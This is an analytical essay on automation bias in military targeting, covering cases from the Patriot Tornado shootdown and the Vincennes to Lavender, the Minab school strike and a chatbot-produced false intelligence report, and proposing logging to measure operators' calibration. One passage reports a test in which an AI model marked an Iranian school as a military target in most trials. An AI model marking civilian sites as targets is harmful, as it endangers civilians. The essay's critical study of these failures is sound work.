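A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The soldiers received no friendly identification signal, probably because of a fault on the aircraft, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board also found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that training had prepared the soldiers for generic threats rather than for false alarms. If they had waited,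 the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

Razin and Alexander's view that the Patriot crews had time to examine the tracks is harder to apply to the Tornado shootdown. The soldiers had a minute, which is long enough to look at a track, but they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force criticised an operating philosophy in which the system worked largely automatically and crews learned to trust its software. The task force counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements during the campaign. With so few real threats, even rare mistakes matter. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong.

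These findings support the view that the Army's training and system setup encouraged over-reliance. They are weaker evidence that individual soldiers trusted the system too much, because the same quick approval would have been right if the object had been a missile.

The soldiers could see data about the track but apparently not why the software had assigned its label. A short reason such as "flight path matches, no friendly signal" might have helped by showing how little evidence supported the label. A confidence score might have made things worse, because a score based on missiles from around the world would have been too high for Iraq.

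### What the *Vincennes* displayed

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and supplied its altitude, speed and transponder signals, and the crew had to identify it. Kahn and colleagues count the case as algorithm aversion, but the US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support that reading, because Aegis had not concluded that the aircraft was an airliner.

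Aegis's recordings correctly showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting only in a mode that civilian aircraft use. But a crew member reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly picked up from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. Others reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, fired on the aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the incident.

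The crew therefore misread or misreported good data rather than rejecting a machine's conclusion. The display made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude. An operator had to read it on a smaller display and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the Navy look at showing ascent or descent on the large screens. Such an indicator would have made one of the decisive facts easy to check, though it would not explain an algorithm.

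### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The officers said Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets. Airwars quotes one source who said they spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

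The Israeli military disputed this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal requirements.

Both sides agree that a system existed and organised intelligence about suspected militants, but they disagree about whether it picked people out and how carefully officers checked the results. This may be partly because one side is describing the rules and the other the practice, as officers under pressure may not have carried out the independent examination the rules required. The source's words "at this stage" also leave it unclear how long the practice lasted and how many officers followed it. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), US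 officials who had studied Israel's approach saw no breach of the laws of war, but described the Israeli military to the journalist Katrina Manson as "leaning in towards autonomous processes".

Twenty seconds could be enough to confirm something obvious, so the admission of having added nothing is more telling. *+972*'s sources said that officers mainly checked whether the target was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civilian whose movements or phone calls resembled a militant's.

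The sources also said that officers knew from a manual check of a sample that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it wrongly. An officer could have used the rate to estimate how often to expect a mistake, but not to work out which names to doubt.

Lavender reportedly had something like a confidence display, which rated how likely each person was to be a militant from 1 to 100. Commanders could lower the cut-off when they wanted more targets. The extra names would probably be wrong more often than those in the original sample, so an officer who still expected 10 per cent errors would trust them too much. Showing the evidence behind each rating might have helped an officer with time to read it, but an officer with 20 seconds might only have felt surer of the approval.

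### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed.

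The physical evidence of a mistake is strong. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

This account comes mostly from anonymous officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry. They said the database used for targeting still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The outdated entry went into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, but Maven did much of that work in minutes. Central Command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

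The officials also said that some personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, some operators trusted Maven to do something it was not built to do. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity. They may also have made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked.

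None of this establishes that an AI chose the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out. In March, the New York Times reported that an earlier preliminary inquiry had found that Central Command officers generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data (summarised in TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). The strike might have happened without Maven, although more slowly and perhaps with more chances for somebody to notice the error.

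Official statements focus on who made the decision. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions". In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), a Central Command spokesman says that AI did the initial screening so that analysts could focus on verification. Both statements can be true of Minab, where humans approved the target but their verification failed.

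Independent investigators for the United Nations found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, which Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes as launching indiscriminate attacks. They said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Their finding is not binding, and it concerns the duty to check rather than Maven's role. The Pentagon had nearly completed its own report by October, but officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report apparently had still not been published in early December.

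No public account mentions an explanation aid accompanying the Minab recommendation. A feature attribution would probably not have helped. If the software recommended the site because the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, a faithful attribution would have highlighted that entry and made the recommendation look sound. A simulation drawing on the same database would have had the same problem. Showing the entry's age beside a recent photograph would have been more useful, as would linking to the analyst's remarks from 2019.

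After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has said publicly how many it missed. Operators who know about it may check less themselves; they had reportedly expected such warnings even when the software did not provide them.

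Software may not be able to catch such a mistake from recent photographs alone. The AI-testing company Vals gave several models satellite images of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials when told the images were real, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. This was a simplified test in which the request implied that there were targets to find, and it is not evidence about what happened in February. But it suggests that an armed force should test an automatic review on known schools and hospitals before operators depend on it.

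### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, a US intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed on 18 September that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report.

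According to CNN's sources, military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had made it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Neither the Pentagon nor the command answered CNN's request for comment, so the story relies on anonymous sources, four of whom described the move to intercept the ship.

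Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias but acknowledges that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The description may fit the analyst, who passed on a serious claim without catching the error. It fits the commanders less well because they treated the document as ordinary intelligence, so any excessive trust they had was in the reporting system rather than a machine.

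Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources.

A written explanation could have made the mistake more convincing. The analyst needed a link from the claim about the cargo to the specific intelligence that supposedly supported it. If there was none, the analyst could have seen that within minutes. Commanders needed to know that AI had helped write the report. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven's computer vision, already puts a standard disclosure on its AI-generated products, according to Airwars. A similar label might have prompted an earlier check here, but if every AI-assisted report had one, readers could not use it to tell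 which reports to doubt.

The case also includes a late but successful rejection. Whether such rejections are common is unknown. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before but gave no count.

### Why incidents cannot give error rates

Public reports don't give a reliable error rate for the targeting process in Iran. Dividing the one school hit in Minab by the 1,000 or more targets that US forces struck on the first day gives 0.1 per cent, but that counts only the error that became famous. UN investigators also condemned a strike the same day in Lamerd, where 22 people died, and a mistake that destroyed an empty warehouse might never come to light. Nobody reports the ordinary cases in which an analyst correctly accepted a label or rejected a bad one, either.

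The armed forces may not know which strikes involved AI. In February 2024, a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's technology chief said that month that machine learning had helped to identify targets for that night's strikes. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then said that the military had "no way of knowing". Airwars reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

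Outcomes are often disputed too. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and a third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

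Even if everyone accepted the survivor's account, it would be unclear how to score the software. Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake would have been treating the people in it as fighters, and a counterfactual image or heat map explaining the detection would not have shown who they were.

Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. These figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced harm. They do not show that it caused harm either, because President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived. The number of strikes that Maven aided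 in Iraq and Syria remains classified (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026).

Even better counts of mistaken strikes would not show whether operators' trust was well calibrated. Suppose a command receives 1,000 AI identifications, approves 900, and later learns that nine of those 900 were wrong. The table shows two histories that fit this record.

| | Command A | Command B |
|---|---|---|
| Right identifications approved | 891 | 891 |
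| Wrong identifications approved | 9 | 9 |
| Right identifications rejected | 100 | 19 |
| Wrong identifications rejected | 0 | 81 |
| Share of wrong identifications approved | 100% | 10% |

Analysts in Command A caught no errors and rejected 100 correct identifications. Command B's analysts caught 90 per cent of the errors, for a d′ of about 3.3. An investigator who studied only approved strikes, or only accidents, could not tell the two commands apart.

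### Records that would measure calibration

To tell the two commands apart, investigators have to check whether the rejected identifications were right, but a random sample is enough. A sample of 50 of the 100 rejections would contain no wrong identifications in Command A and about 40 in Command B. Investigators would also need a random sample of approvals, including ones that nobody has complained about.

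For each sampled output, the log would have to preserve:

- what the operator saw, including any confidence score or reason, the age of the underlying data and the software version;
- the conditions, such as terrain, weather and time available;
- which evidence the operator opened, how long the decision took and whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected the output;
- the operator's own judgement before seeing the output, where the work allows it.

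People who do not know what the software or the operator decided should then determine the right answer from other evidence, such as later imagery or interviews on the ground. They should mark a case as unknown if they cannot settle it, because counting every unresolved strike as correct would make the system look most accurate in the places that were hardest to investigate.

Journalists have shown that part of this is possible. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how Azmat Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 air strikes in a sample area of northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians. They could calculate this share because they began with an area instead of a list of known accidents. They did not have the military's logs, which an inquiry would need to connect each strike with an AI output and an operator's response.

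A lack of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle for target identification. If 5 per cent of a system's identifications are wrong, 2,000 identifications will include roughly the 100 errors needed for a reasonable estimate of the catch rate. A busy command could accumulate that many identifications in weeks, although establishing which were correct would take longer. Draft plans are harder to assess because there are fewer of them and often no agreed right answer.

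Measuring whether an explanation aid helps would require comparing units that have it with units that don't. Armed forces often introduce software one unit at a time, so they could make this comparison during the rollout if they chose the order at random.

Secrecy limits who can examine the logs, but inspectors with security clearances could do so and publish rates without naming targets. A provision in the House defence bill would require less. According to The Straits Times, it would make the Pentagon give Congress the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. Legislators would then have a fuller account of one failure, but no sample of ordinary decisions to compare it with.
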